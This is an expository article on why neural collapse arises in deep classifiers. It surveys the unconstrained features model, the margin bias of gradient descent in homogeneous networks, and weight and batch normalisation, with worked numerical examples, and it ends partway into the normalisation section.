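# Why Neural Collapse Arises: Weight Decay, Normalisation, SGD and the Implicit Bias of Homogeneous Networks

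## Neural collapse and the training recipe behind it

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in the last layer of a neural network trained to sort inputs into classes. It forms when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. The network's internal representations of all the training images in one class, such as cats, converge towards a single point. The points for the different classes settle at equal distances from one another, and the weights of the final layer line up with them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named and documented the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

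The usual training objective has no term that rewards such a pattern, so its regularity needs an explanation. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at MIT have looked for one in ordinary parts of training: weight decay, which shrinks the weights; normalisation, which rescales the weights or the signals they produce; and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data.

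### The geometry of the last layer

A deep classifier has two parts. The first and far larger part turns an input x into a list of p numbers, h(x), called the last-layer features. The second is a linear classifier, which has a matrix W with one row w_c for each of the C classes, and a bias b_c for each class. It gives class c the score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c and predicts the class with the highest score.

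Take a training set with N examples of each class. The class mean μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all NC examples. Two matrices then describe the scatter:

Σ_W = average over all examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over the classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Neural collapse consists of four limits, usually numbered NC1 to NC4. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far features lie from their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means lie from the global mean. In the table, M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ_G, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none.

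| Property | Limit | Usual measure (zero at full collapse) |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | The features of a class coincide with their class mean | trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C |
| NC2, simplex ETF | The centred class means have equal lengths, and every pair has cosine −1/(C−1) | Standard deviation of the lengths over their average; average gap between the cosines and −1/(C−1) |
| NC3, self-duality | Each w_c points in the direction of μ_c − μ_G | Squared distance between Wᵀ/‖W‖ and M/‖M‖ |
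| NC4, nearest class mean | The highest score always belongs to the class with the closest mean | Share of examples on which the two rules disagree |

NC1 is measured as a ratio because Σ_W alone depends on the scale of the features. If every feature shrank to a tenth of its size, Σ_W would fall a hundredfold but the geometry would not change. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) make this point in a footnote to *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, which corrects the simpler 2020 statement that Σ_W → 0. They add that Σ_W never reached zero in their experiments. More generally, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that the measures of collapse tend to level off at small positive values in runs of finite length, and that no agreed threshold separates a collapsed network from one that is merely close.

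NC4 follows from the other properties when the global mean is zero and the biases are equal. The squared distance from h to μ_c is ‖h‖² − 2⟨h, μ_c⟩ + ‖μ_c‖². The first term is the same for all classes, and so is the last when the means have equal length. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest ⟨h, μ_c⟩, and by NC3 that class also has the highest score.

The "simplex ETF" (simplex equiangular tight frame) in NC2 is a set of C equal-length vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(C−1). This is the widest angle that C vectors can all make with one another. The sum of C unit vectors with common cosine q has squared length C + C(C−1)q, which cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C−1). Equality means that the vectors sum to zero.

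With three classes the standard formula, √(C/(C−1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/C), where I is the identity matrix and 1 the column of ones, gives the columns

v₁ = (2, −1, −1)/√6, v₂ = (−1, 2, −1)/√6, v₃ = (−1, −1, 2)/√6.

Each has squared length (4 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1. The inner product of v₁ and v₂ is (−2 − 2 + 1)/6 = −1/2, and the other pairs give the same value, so the vectors are 120 degrees apart. They also sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. With four classes, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle shrinks as classes are added, to about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

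### How the networks learn

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. The exact gradient of the loss over the whole training set is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a mini-batch, often 128 or 256 randomly drawn examples. Most practitioners add momentum, a running sum V of past gradients. With g for the mini-batch gradient, η for the learning rate and β for the momentum coefficient, one step is

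V ← βV + g, then W ← W − ηV,

and the same rule applies to the weights of every layer. At the common value β = 0.9, a gradient that stayed constant would build up in V to ten times its size. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. The "coupled" form adds λW to the gradient, giving V ← βV + g + λW. This is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The "decoupled" form leaves weight decay out of V and shrinks the weights directly, using W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηV. Without momentum, the two forms of SGD are identical. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and no momentum, weight decay removes 0.005% of a weight per step, or about 2% over an epoch of 390 steps. Over hundreds of epochs, this shrinks the weights substantially unless the gradient of the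 loss counteracts it.

The two losses that matter here, the square loss and cross-entropy, both compare the scores f(x) with a one-hot label y, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The square loss is ½‖f(x) − y‖², averaged over the examples. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The two losses behave differently once an example is correctly classified. If a three-class example has scores (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, the square loss is zero and cross-entropy is about 0.55. If the scores grow to (10, 0, 0), cross-entropy drops below 0.0001, but the square loss rises to 40.5. Scaling up the scores of a correctly classified example always lowers cross-entropy, so its gradient keeps pushing the weights to grow, and weight decay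 counteracts this. The square loss is smallest when the scores equal the label.

Batch normalisation, the remaining ingredient, standardises each unit's activation over the mini-batch and then rescales it by a learned factor.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They used cross-entropy loss and SGD with momentum 0.9. Weight decay was 0.0005, or 0.0001 on ImageNet. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had fitted their data. They call this later period the terminal phase of training. In principle it starts when the training error reaches zero, but they started it at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can prevent a perfect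 score. Throughout this phase, with the training error already at or near zero, the features and classifier weights kept moving towards all four limits.

Neural collapse also occurs with the square loss. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021, preprint) repeated the measurements with that loss on the same three families of network and five of the datasets, each with ten classes. Collapse was, if anything, faster than with cross-entropy, except for ResNet and DenseNet on STL-10, where it was slower or the trends were inconsistent. Han and colleagues also split the square loss into one part for the arrangement of the class means and another for the scatter within classes. The first part shrank faster, so it seems that the classes take up their positions early and the features of each class then contract.

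There is much less evidence on the cause. Every run in both papers combined SGD, weight decay and batch normalisation. Han and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and leave the role of each ingredient as an open question. Thirty-six pairings of network and dataset establish that the full recipe produces collapse, but none of them omits an ingredient, so they cannot show which one matters, or whether any does.

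### Cutting the network away

Most theorists responded by simplifying. Modern networks have so many parameters that they can give their training examples almost any features, even when the labels are random. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, therefore dropped every layer before the last and treated each feature vector as a free variable that gradient descent adjusts directly. This is the unconstrained features model. Write H for the matrix whose NC columns are the features and Y for the matrix of one-hot labels. With the square loss and a penalty on each variable, the objective is

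(1/(2NC)) ‖WH + b1ᵀ − Y‖² + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

The version without a bias has a solution short enough to work out. Fix the product Z = WH. Among all ways to split Z into two factors, the cheapest costs √(λ_W λ_H) times the sum of Z's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. What remains is a convex problem in Z alone: stay close to Y, but pay for every unit of singular value. Y has C singular values, all equal to √N. The best Z keeps the directions of Y and lowers each singular value by the same amount, NC√(λ_W λ_H), which gives

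Z = (1 − c)Y, with c = C√(N λ_W λ_H).

Two examples of one class have the same column in Y, and the split with the smallest penalty gives them the same feature vector, which is NC1. The rows of Y are orthogonal and equally long, so the class means are too, and the rows of W are parallel to them. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, prove by a different route that every global minimiser has this form when c is below 1 and there are at least C feature dimensions. When c is above 1, the weights and features are all zero at the minimum. With ten classes, 100 examples of each and both penalties at 0.001, c is 0.1, and the score of the correct class is 0.9 instead of 1.

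Subtracting the global mean turns orthogonal class means into a simplex ETF. For three classes, (1, 0, 0) minus (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is v₁ from above up to scale. Tirer and Bruna show that if the model has an unpenalised bias, the bias absorbs the global mean and the features form a simplex ETF without centring.

Gradient descent also has to find these minimisers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* that, with a penalty on the bias as well, every critical point of the objective is either a global minimiser or a strict saddle, a point from which some direction curves downhill. Any method that escapes such saddles ends at a global minimiser, where NC1 and NC3 hold. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) had proved the counterpart for cross-entropy in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained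 Features*, with the simplex ETF as the only minimiser up to rotation and scale. In their experiments, SGD and two quite different optimisers, Adam and L-BFGS, all led to collapse, and they concluded that the loss and the surplus of parameters matter more than the algorithm.

This is a convincing explanation of why the pattern is optimal, but a much weaker one of what produces it in a real network, partly because the model collapses too easily. With penalties, collapse is the only optimum. Without them, infinitely many solutions have zero loss and only some are collapsed, yet Mixon and colleagues found that gradient descent still approaches collapse if it starts close enough to zero. Han and colleagues also set the penalties to zero, and derived collapse by continually rescaling the features to keep their within-class covariance fixed. So a penalty, a small starting point or a form of normalisation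 can each produce the pattern in this model. Real training uses a penalty and normalisation together, and a proof that one of them suffices when features are free variables does not show which one causes collapse in a real network.

The penalty on H is also a stand-in, because engineers apply weight decay to the weights of all layers, not to features. Zhou and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that small weights force small features when inputs are bounded. That is true, but small features do not imply small weights, and the weights with the smallest penalty need not produce the features with the smallest penalty.

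The model also has no input data. According to *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), a real two-layer network can produce the ideal features only if some first-layer weight matrix maps the actual inputs onto them, which depends on the dataset. The model also omits mini-batches, and its choice of optimiser doesn't matter, since any method that escapes saddles reaches collapse. Yet Zhao and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser with decoupled weight decay, to train networks that fitted their training data without collapsing.

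Studying the effect of weight decay requires a model that keeps the layers it acts on. Rangamani and Banburski (2022), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and the role of Weight Decay*, minimise the square loss of a complete network plus (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖², summed over all its layers. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, a 2023 paper from the same MIT line of work, also keeps the lower layers, writing the network as f(x) = W_L h(x), where h(x) is their output. Both analyses are restricted to homogeneous networks without bias terms. Han and colleagues object that this rules out the skip connections of ResNet and DenseNet, and that the MIT analysis replaces batch normalisation with weight normalisation.

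## Homogeneous networks and the bias toward large margins

Poggio and colleagues work with homogeneous networks because the overall scale of the weights can then be separated from everything else about the network. A network is homogeneous if multiplying any one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Plain ReLU networks have this property. The ReLU, the function applied between layers, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. The same is true of convolution and max-pooling. Bias terms break the property because they add a constant that doesn't scale with the weights. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break it.

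### Scale, direction and margin

Let a ReLU network have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The rows of its first weight matrix W₁ are (1, 2) and (3, −1), and its second layer is W₂ = (2, −1). For the input x = (1, 1), the hidden neurons receive 3 and 2. The ReLU doesn't change these values because both are positive, so the output is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. Doubling W₁ doubles the hidden values to 6 and 4 and gives an output of 8. Doubling W₂ as well gives 16. In general, multiplying the weights of all L layers by a > 0 multiplies the output by a^L. This fails if the output has a bias of 1, because doubling W₁ then raises the output from 5 to 9 instead of 10.

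The proofs below depend on an identity that follows from homogeneity in one line. Multiply layer k by a, so that the output becomes a·f(W; x), and differentiate both sides with respect to a at a = 1. The chain rule gives the left-hand side and the right-hand side is simply the output:

⟨W_k, ∂f/∂W_k⟩ = f(W; x) for every layer k.

In the example, the gradient with respect to W₁ has rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Multiplying it entry by entry with W₁ and adding up gives the inner product, 2 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 4. The gradient with respect to W₂ is (3, 2), and its inner product with W₂ is 2·3 − 1·2, which is also 4 even though the two layers have different weights and gradients.

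Now write ρ_k for the Frobenius norm of W_k, V_k = W_k/ρ_k for the normalised weights, and ρ for the product of all the ρ_k. Homogeneity lets every norm come out to the front:

f(W; x) = ρ f(V; x).

The norms in the example are √15 and √5, so ρ is about 8.66 and the normalised output f(V; x) is about 0.46. For a binary problem with labels y = ±1, the margin of an example is y f(V; x). It is positive exactly when the network classifies the example correctly, and it does not change when the weights grow without changing direction. The margin of the training set is the smallest margin of any example in it.

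### How weight decay evens out the layers

Homogeneity also lets different weights produce the same outputs. Multiplying W₁ by 100 and dividing W₂ by 100 can make a balanced network lopsided, but it leaves every output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient flow does not drift towards lopsided networks.

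Their result follows from the identity. Under gradient flow the squared norm of layer k changes at the rate −2⟨W_k, ∂E/∂W_k⟩, where E is the training loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of E is a sum over examples, and each term is the slope of the loss at that example times ∂f/∂W_k. The inner product with W_k turns each term into slope times output, which no longer depends on k. All layers' squared norms therefore grow or shrink at the same rate, and

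d/dt (‖W_k‖² − ‖W_j‖²) = 0.

In the small network the difference is 15 − 5 = 10, and it stays 10. If training raises the first squared norm to 1,015, the second will be 1,005. The argument works for any differentiable loss. It also applies to each hidden neuron in a fully connected network, so the squared norm of the neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights is constant. Weights that start small therefore stay nearly balanced. Consecutive linear layers obey a stronger matrix version of this rule.

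Weight decay gradually removes any initial difference D between the squared norms of two layers. It adds −λW_k to dW_k/dt for each layer, which contributes −2λ‖W_k‖² to the rate of change of the squared norm. Then dD/dt = −2λD, so D(t) = D(0)e^(−2λt). A step of SGD with learning rate η covers roughly η units of this time. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and no momentum, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps, or 18 epochs of 390 steps.

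Real training takes steps of finite size, and Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out the correction. A step −ηg changes the squared norm of a layer by an extra η²‖g‖², which gradient flow ignores. Accumulated over training, and discounted by weight decay, the extra terms give

D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) (‖g_k‖² − ‖g_j‖²) dτ.

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on a VGG-16 network without batch normalisation, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. The measured difference between two neighbouring convolutional layers followed the formula almost perfectly. When weight decay was strong enough, it outweighed the gradient term and the difference decayed exponentially to zero. With weaker decay the curves were irregular. The exponential law is therefore exact only in the limit of very small steps, and two layers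 whose gradients continue to differ in size keep some difference in norm.

### Training without a penalty

Neural collapse is most interesting to explain when the network is trained without weight decay or normalisation. Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the many solutions that fit the data rather than others. For losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, this bias is toward solutions with large margins.

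The exponential loss shows the mechanism most simply. Write m_n for the margin of example n, so that the loss is E = Σ exp(−ρ m_n). Suppose training has reached a point where every m_n is positive. Splitting gradient flow into the growth of each layer and the turning of each layer gives two equations, which Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, made the centre of their analysis:

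dρ_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k) Σ e^(−ρ m_n) m_n

dV_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k²) Σ e^(−ρ m_n) y_n (∂f(V; x_n)/∂V_k − V_k f(V; x_n))

The identity also holds for the normalised network, so f(V; x_n) is the component of the gradient along V_k. The bracket in the second equation is what remains of the gradient after removing that component, so it can change the direction of the weights but not their length.

Once the data are separated, every term on the right-hand side of the first equation is positive, so every ρ_k grows. This growth never stops, because no finite ρ brings the exponential loss to zero.

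As ρ grows, the loss and its gradient come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins, those closest to the boundary. For two examples with margins 0.1 and 0.2, the losses at ρ = 10 are e^(−1) and e^(−2), so the first has 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient as the second. At ρ = 100 the losses are e^(−10) and e^(−20), and the first has 22,000 times as much weight.

The direction then has to settle, for a slightly subtle reason. Both equations slow down as the exponentials shrink, so the slowing of V_k alone proves nothing about where it ends up. What matters is how far the weights turn for each unit of growth. Dividing the second equation by the rate of growth of log ρ_k cancels the common factor and leaves

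dV_k / d log ρ_k = Σ e^(−ρ m_n) y_n (bracket_n) / Σ e^(−ρ m_n) m_n.

Since log ρ_k goes to infinity, the weights would keep changing direction forever unless this weighted average of brackets tends to zero. So at the limit, no small change in the direction of one layer's weights improves the margins of the closest examples to first order.

From this, Banburski and colleagues claimed that once training has separated the data, plain gradient descent, gradient descent with every layer held at norm 1, and weight normalisation all have the same stationary directions. They identified these directions with maximum-margin solutions, or equivalently with the solutions of smallest weight norm that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On this view, ordinary training controls the network's complexity without weight decay.

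The derivation supports only part of that conclusion. It keeps only the example with the smallest margin and obtains the condition ∂f(V; x₁)/∂V_k = V_k f(V; x₁). Usually several examples tie for the smallest margin, and then the condition has to hold only for a weighted sum over those examples. A point where the gradient vanishes is also not always a maximum. Banburski and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed training separates the data, and that they worked in continuous time and left a careful analysis of discrete steps "to better mathematicians". They also conceded that a finite training run may never reach the single-example regime.

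### What the theorems guarantee

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the margin grows during training. They assumed an exponential-type loss, a total loss that drops below 1 at some point, and a homogeneous network with mild regularity, which ReLU networks satisfy. A total loss below 1 guarantees perfect training accuracy, since a single misclassified example would add at least 1 to it.

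The smallest margin can dip for short periods, so they tracked a smoothed version,

γ̃ = log(1/E) / ‖W‖^L,

where ‖W‖ is the norm of all the weights taken together. (Dividing by ‖W‖^L instead of ρ changes the margin by a constant factor when the layers have equal norms.) Write q_n for the label times the unnormalised output. The total loss lies between exp(−q_min) and the number of examples times exp(−q_min), so log(1/E) differs from the smallest score q_min by at most the logarithm of the number of examples. Dividing by a norm that grows without limit makes the difference vanish.

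The proof that γ̃ never falls under gradient flow is short enough to follow. Adding up the identity over all L layers gives the growth of the weights:

½ d‖W‖²/dt = L Σ e^(−q_n) q_n ≥ L · E log(1/E),

because every q_n is at least q_min, which is at least log(1/E). Meanwhile the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. That speed has an outward part, which lengthens the weights, and a sideways part, which turns them. The outward part alone contributes ½ d‖W‖²/dt times d log‖W‖/dt. Dividing by E log(1/E) and using the inequality gives

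d/dt log log(1/E) ≥ L · d/dt log‖W‖,

and moving the right-hand side over makes this d/dt log γ̃ ≥ 0. The sideways part, dropped so far, adds a positive amount whenever the weights turn. So the smoothed margin rises strictly as long as the direction is still changing.

Lyu and Li also found that this process is slow, with the norm ‖W‖ growing like (log t)^(1/L) and the loss falling like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)). By these rates the product ρ is of order log t at every depth, so doubling it means squaring the training time. *Theory III* instead has ρ growing faster than logarithmically in deep networks. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits for 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, its normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

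Their second theorem describes the limit. Any direction in which the weights end up is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise ½‖W‖² subject to y_n f(W; x_n) ≥ 1 for every example.

A KKT point is the counterpart, in constrained optimisation, of a point with zero gradient. Here, the weights at a KKT point are a linear combination of the gradients of y_n f with non-negative coefficients, and only examples whose score is exactly 1 have positive coefficients. The theorem covers gradient flow on ReLU networks, but for gradient descent with discrete steps, Lyu and Li needed smooth activations.

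Earlier proofs did not rule out weights whose direction keeps circling, and there is a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow does this. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that for networks built from the usual layers, the normalised weights W/‖W‖ trace a path of finite length and so converge. The margin of every training example therefore converges, not just the smallest. If the network is also smooth enough, its negative gradient ends up pointing in the same direction as the weights. In experiments on CIFAR images, Ji and Telgarsky saw the margins settle both in a version of AlexNet without biases, which the theory covers, and in a DenseNet, which it does not. Both runs used SGD without weight decay.

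### A stationary margin can be a poor one

For linear classifiers, every KKT point has the largest margin, but this is not guaranteed for ReLU networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample. The network has two hidden ReLU neurons, with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. There are two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1.

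Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with v₁ positive, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient and never moves, while the first converges in direction to w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2. This gives each input a score of 2 · 2 · ¼ = 1, and the squared norm of the weights is 4 + 4 = 8. A network with one neuron for each input, w₁ along (1, ¼) and w₂ along (−1, ¼), would reach the same scores with a squared norm of about 3.9. Gradient flow therefore ends with less than half the best possible normalised margin.

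The limit is not even a local optimum, because switching the second neuron on slightly lowers the norm. Vardi and colleagues showed that standard random initialisations produce such a start with constant probability, and that small changes to the inputs do not remove the problem. The gap between the limit's norm and the smallest possible norm has no upper bound. If ¼ is replaced by 0.01, the inputs point in nearly opposite directions, and the squared norm is 200 at the limit but about 4 at the optimum.

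Their other results vary a good deal with the architecture.

| Network, after training by gradient flow | Margin at the limit |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network, any depth | Largest possible |
| Two-layer linear network without shared weights, no neuron's weights vanishing | Largest possible |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU network | Possibly not even a local maximum |
| Two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, if no training input gives any neuron exactly zero input | A local maximum, possibly not the largest |
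| Two-layer convolutional network, linear or ReLU | Possibly not even a local maximum |
| Sparse (diagonal) network with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | Possibly not even a local maximum |

Training a homogeneous network improves the margin, which settles at a stationary value. The common claim that gradient descent maximises the margin has been proved only for special architectures.

Even when gradient descent converges to the best solution, it may still be far from it when training stops. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied two ReLU neurons trained on two points with opposite labels, −1 and 1 on a line, in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. Gradient descent moves the decision threshold towards the midpoint, 0, which is the best place for it. The threshold equals the difference of the two neurons' biases divided by the difference of their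 weights. The numerator tends to a constant set by the initial weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. For almost every initialisation, the distance to the midpoint therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

The choice of optimiser changes which margin grows. All the results above measure weights by the Euclidean norm, which suits gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam tends towards KKT points of the margin-maximisation problem in which the largest absolute value of any weight replaces the Euclidean norm. For Muon, a recent optimiser that orthogonalises each layer's update, the norm is the largest singular value of any layer. For a linear classifier with the single training input (2, 1), the Euclidean margin is largest for weights along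 (2, 1), whereas the Adam-type margin is largest for weights along (1, 1).

These proofs assume a decaying learning rate, weights that converge in direction, and a smooth network, which excludes the plain ReLU. They also drop the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work that kept the constant found a bias toward the Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant and Adam then acts like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi argue that real training never reaches that stage.

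### Does a large margin bring collapse?

A linear classifier without bias is enough to show that the two are different. Suppose the positive class contains (1, 2) and (4, 1), and the negative class contains (−1, 1) and (−3, 1). The direction with the largest margin is v = (1, 0), and the four margins are 1, 4, 1 and 3. The first example of each class lies on the margin, and these two examples determine v, which is parallel to neither. The other two have no influence, so moving (4, 1) to (40, 1) would leave the solution unchanged.

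Neural collapse requires more than this. If all features of a class coincide, all examples of that class get the same score, but here the scores within a class differ by a factor of three or four. Further training only brings the weights closer to (1, 0) and the margins closer to these unequal values. A deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can change the features it classifies. But the exponential loss does little to move an example closer to the rest of its class once its margin is large, because the example then contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

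In the unconstrained features model the matter looks different because every example has its own feature vector and pays for it separately. A score above the minimum wastes norm, so the solution with the largest margin gives every example the same margin. In a real network all examples share the same weights, and a long input can get a large score at no extra cost. (The square loss penalises scores that overshoot, so it treats comfortable margins differently.)

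Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly how much collapse the implicit bias can produce in one such real network, a two-layer ReLU network without biases. They studied training by gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss for two classes and on cross-entropy for more, without weight decay, normalisation or mini-batch noise.

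The main assumption Min and colleagues make is that the data are "orthogonally separable": any two inputs of the same class have a positive inner product, and any two inputs of different classes have a negative one. This is a strong condition. Raw pixel values are never negative, so images can meet it only after preprocessing that shifts them. Min and colleagues justify the assumption partly by noting that a network with a single hidden layer has limited power to produce collapse. They also report that simple real data satisfy it approximately and behave as the theorem predicts.

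The weights must also start small, at scale ε, and balanced, meaning that each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. Gradient flow then preserves this equality throughout training, by the law of Du and colleagues.

For two classes, the proof has two phases. At first the weights stay tiny for a time of order log(1/ε), and the neurons mostly just change direction. Neurons with a positive outgoing weight rotate towards the average direction of the positive class, and those with a negative outgoing weight rotate towards that of the negative class. Some neurons become inactive on every input and stop receiving gradient. Once the remaining neurons have aligned, each responds to only one class, because inputs from the other class have a negative inner product with its weights. The two classes then activate separate sets of neurons, so every feature of one class is orthogonal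 to every feature of the other.

From then on the ReLU plays no further role, since each surviving neuron is always on for its own class and always off for the other. The network has split into two independent linear networks, one per class, and the result of Ji and Telgarsky on linear networks applies to each. The matrix of incoming weights for class k tends in direction to a matrix of rank one, which responds to the input only through its component along u_k, the direction that gives the inputs of class k their largest margin. The features at the limit are

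h(x) = s_k ⟨u_k, x⟩ φ_k for every training input x of class k,

where φ_k is a unit vector that the whole class shares, and s_k is a constant that is larger for classes with smaller margins.

For example, let the positive class be (1, ½), (1, −½) and (3, 0), and let the negative class be its mirror image, (−1, ½), (−1, −½) and (−3, 0). Then u₊ = (1, 0) and both constants are ½. The features of the three positive examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the same unit vector. They have collapsed onto a line but not to a point, and the third is three times as far out as the others, just as its input is three times as far along u₊.

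The other properties of neural collapse also appear in altered form. The class means are orthogonal, as in the unconstrained features model without a bias. They cannot form a simplex ETF directly, because ReLU features are non-negative and two non-negative vectors cannot have a negative cosine. If the means have equal lengths, centring them gives a simplex ETF, as in that model. For more than two classes, the classifier weights line up with the centred class directions, each weighted by its s_k, and form an exact simplex ETF when all the s_k are equal.

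With more than two classes the theorem asks for a good deal more. Each neuron must start out already leaning towards one class, in both its incoming and its outgoing weights. The data must satisfy

(longest input / shortest input)² < (2C − 3) · c_diff · c_same²,

where C is the number of classes, c_same is a lower bound on the cosine between inputs of the same class, and −c_diff is an upper bound on the cosine between inputs of different classes. For ten classes c_diff is at most 1/9, which a simplex ETF attains. Even if all inputs had the same length, any two inputs of one class would then need a cosine above about 0.73. Min and colleagues believe that a better proof would not need these conditions.

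Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient flow separates the classes and aligns the features within each class, even without weight decay, normalisation or SGD. The remaining spread within each class is the spread of the inputs along u_k, and longer training does not reduce it. Rescaling every feature vector to unit length would remove it, and Min and colleagues suggest that this may be part of what normalisation layers contribute to neural collapse.

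## Batch normalisation and weight normalisation

Normalisation may remove the spread within classes that gradient flow leaves. Papyan and colleagues documented neural collapse in networks that used batch normalisation, but the MIT group based its theory on weight normalisation, so how well the theory applies to those networks depends on how similar the two methods are.

### The two formulas

Weight normalisation writes a weight vector w as a length times a direction,

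w = g · v/‖v‖,

and trains the number g and the vector v in place of w. Usually w holds the incoming weights of one unit. The MIT group applies the idea to the whole weight matrix of a layer, with the Frobenius norm as its length. Only the direction of v affects the network, so the gradient with respect to v is always perpendicular to v. Under gradient flow the length ‖v‖ therefore never changes, and if it starts at 1 it stays there.

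Batch normalisation works on activations. Let z_i be a unit's activation on example i of a mini-batch, and let z̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of these activations over the mini-batch. The layer outputs

BN(z_i) = γ (z_i − z̄)/s + b,

where γ and b are learned numbers, one pair for each unit. (Implementations add a tiny constant to s² to avoid dividing by zero.) If the four activations in a small batch are 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. The standardised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and with γ = 2 and b = 0 the outputs are twice these. Whatever comes in, the outputs over the batch have mean b and standard deviation |γ|.

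### A constraint in place of a layer

Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, make the "key assumption" that the main property of batch normalisation and weight normalisation is that they normalise the weight matrices, and that the constraint ‖V_k‖ = 1 captures this. The constraint is much easier to analyse than an extra layer, and it leaves the network homogeneous, so the output is still ρ f(V; x) and the identity ⟨V_k, ∂f/∂V_k⟩ = f still holds.

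Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper on dynamics, work the model out in detail. They normalise every layer except the last. The last layer is W_L = ρV_L, so it carries the whole scale of the network, and weight decay reduces to a penalty λρ². For two classes, with m_n for the margin of example n, the task is to minimise

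(1/N) Σ (1 − ρ m_n)² + λρ², subject to ‖V_k‖² = 1 for every layer.

A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into an extra term of the objective. Here the term is ν_k(‖V_k‖² − 1), and the number ν_k has to take, at each moment, whatever value keeps the constraint satisfied. Gradient flow on the extended objective gives

dV_k/dt = (2ρ/N) Σ (1 − ρ m_n) ∂m_n/∂V_k − 2ν_k V_k.

The norm of V_k stays at 1 only if its rate of change is perpendicular to V_k. So take the inner product of both sides with V_k and set it to zero. By the identity, ⟨V_k, ∂m_n/∂V_k⟩ is m_n, and ⟨V_k, V_k⟩ is 1, which leaves

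ν_k = (1/N) Σ ρ m_n (1 − ρ m_n).

The multiplier is the same for every layer. Substituting it back gives the equation on which the rest of the MIT analysis rests:

dV_k/dt = (2ρ/N) Σ (1 − ρ m_n) (∂m_n/∂V_k − m_n V_k).

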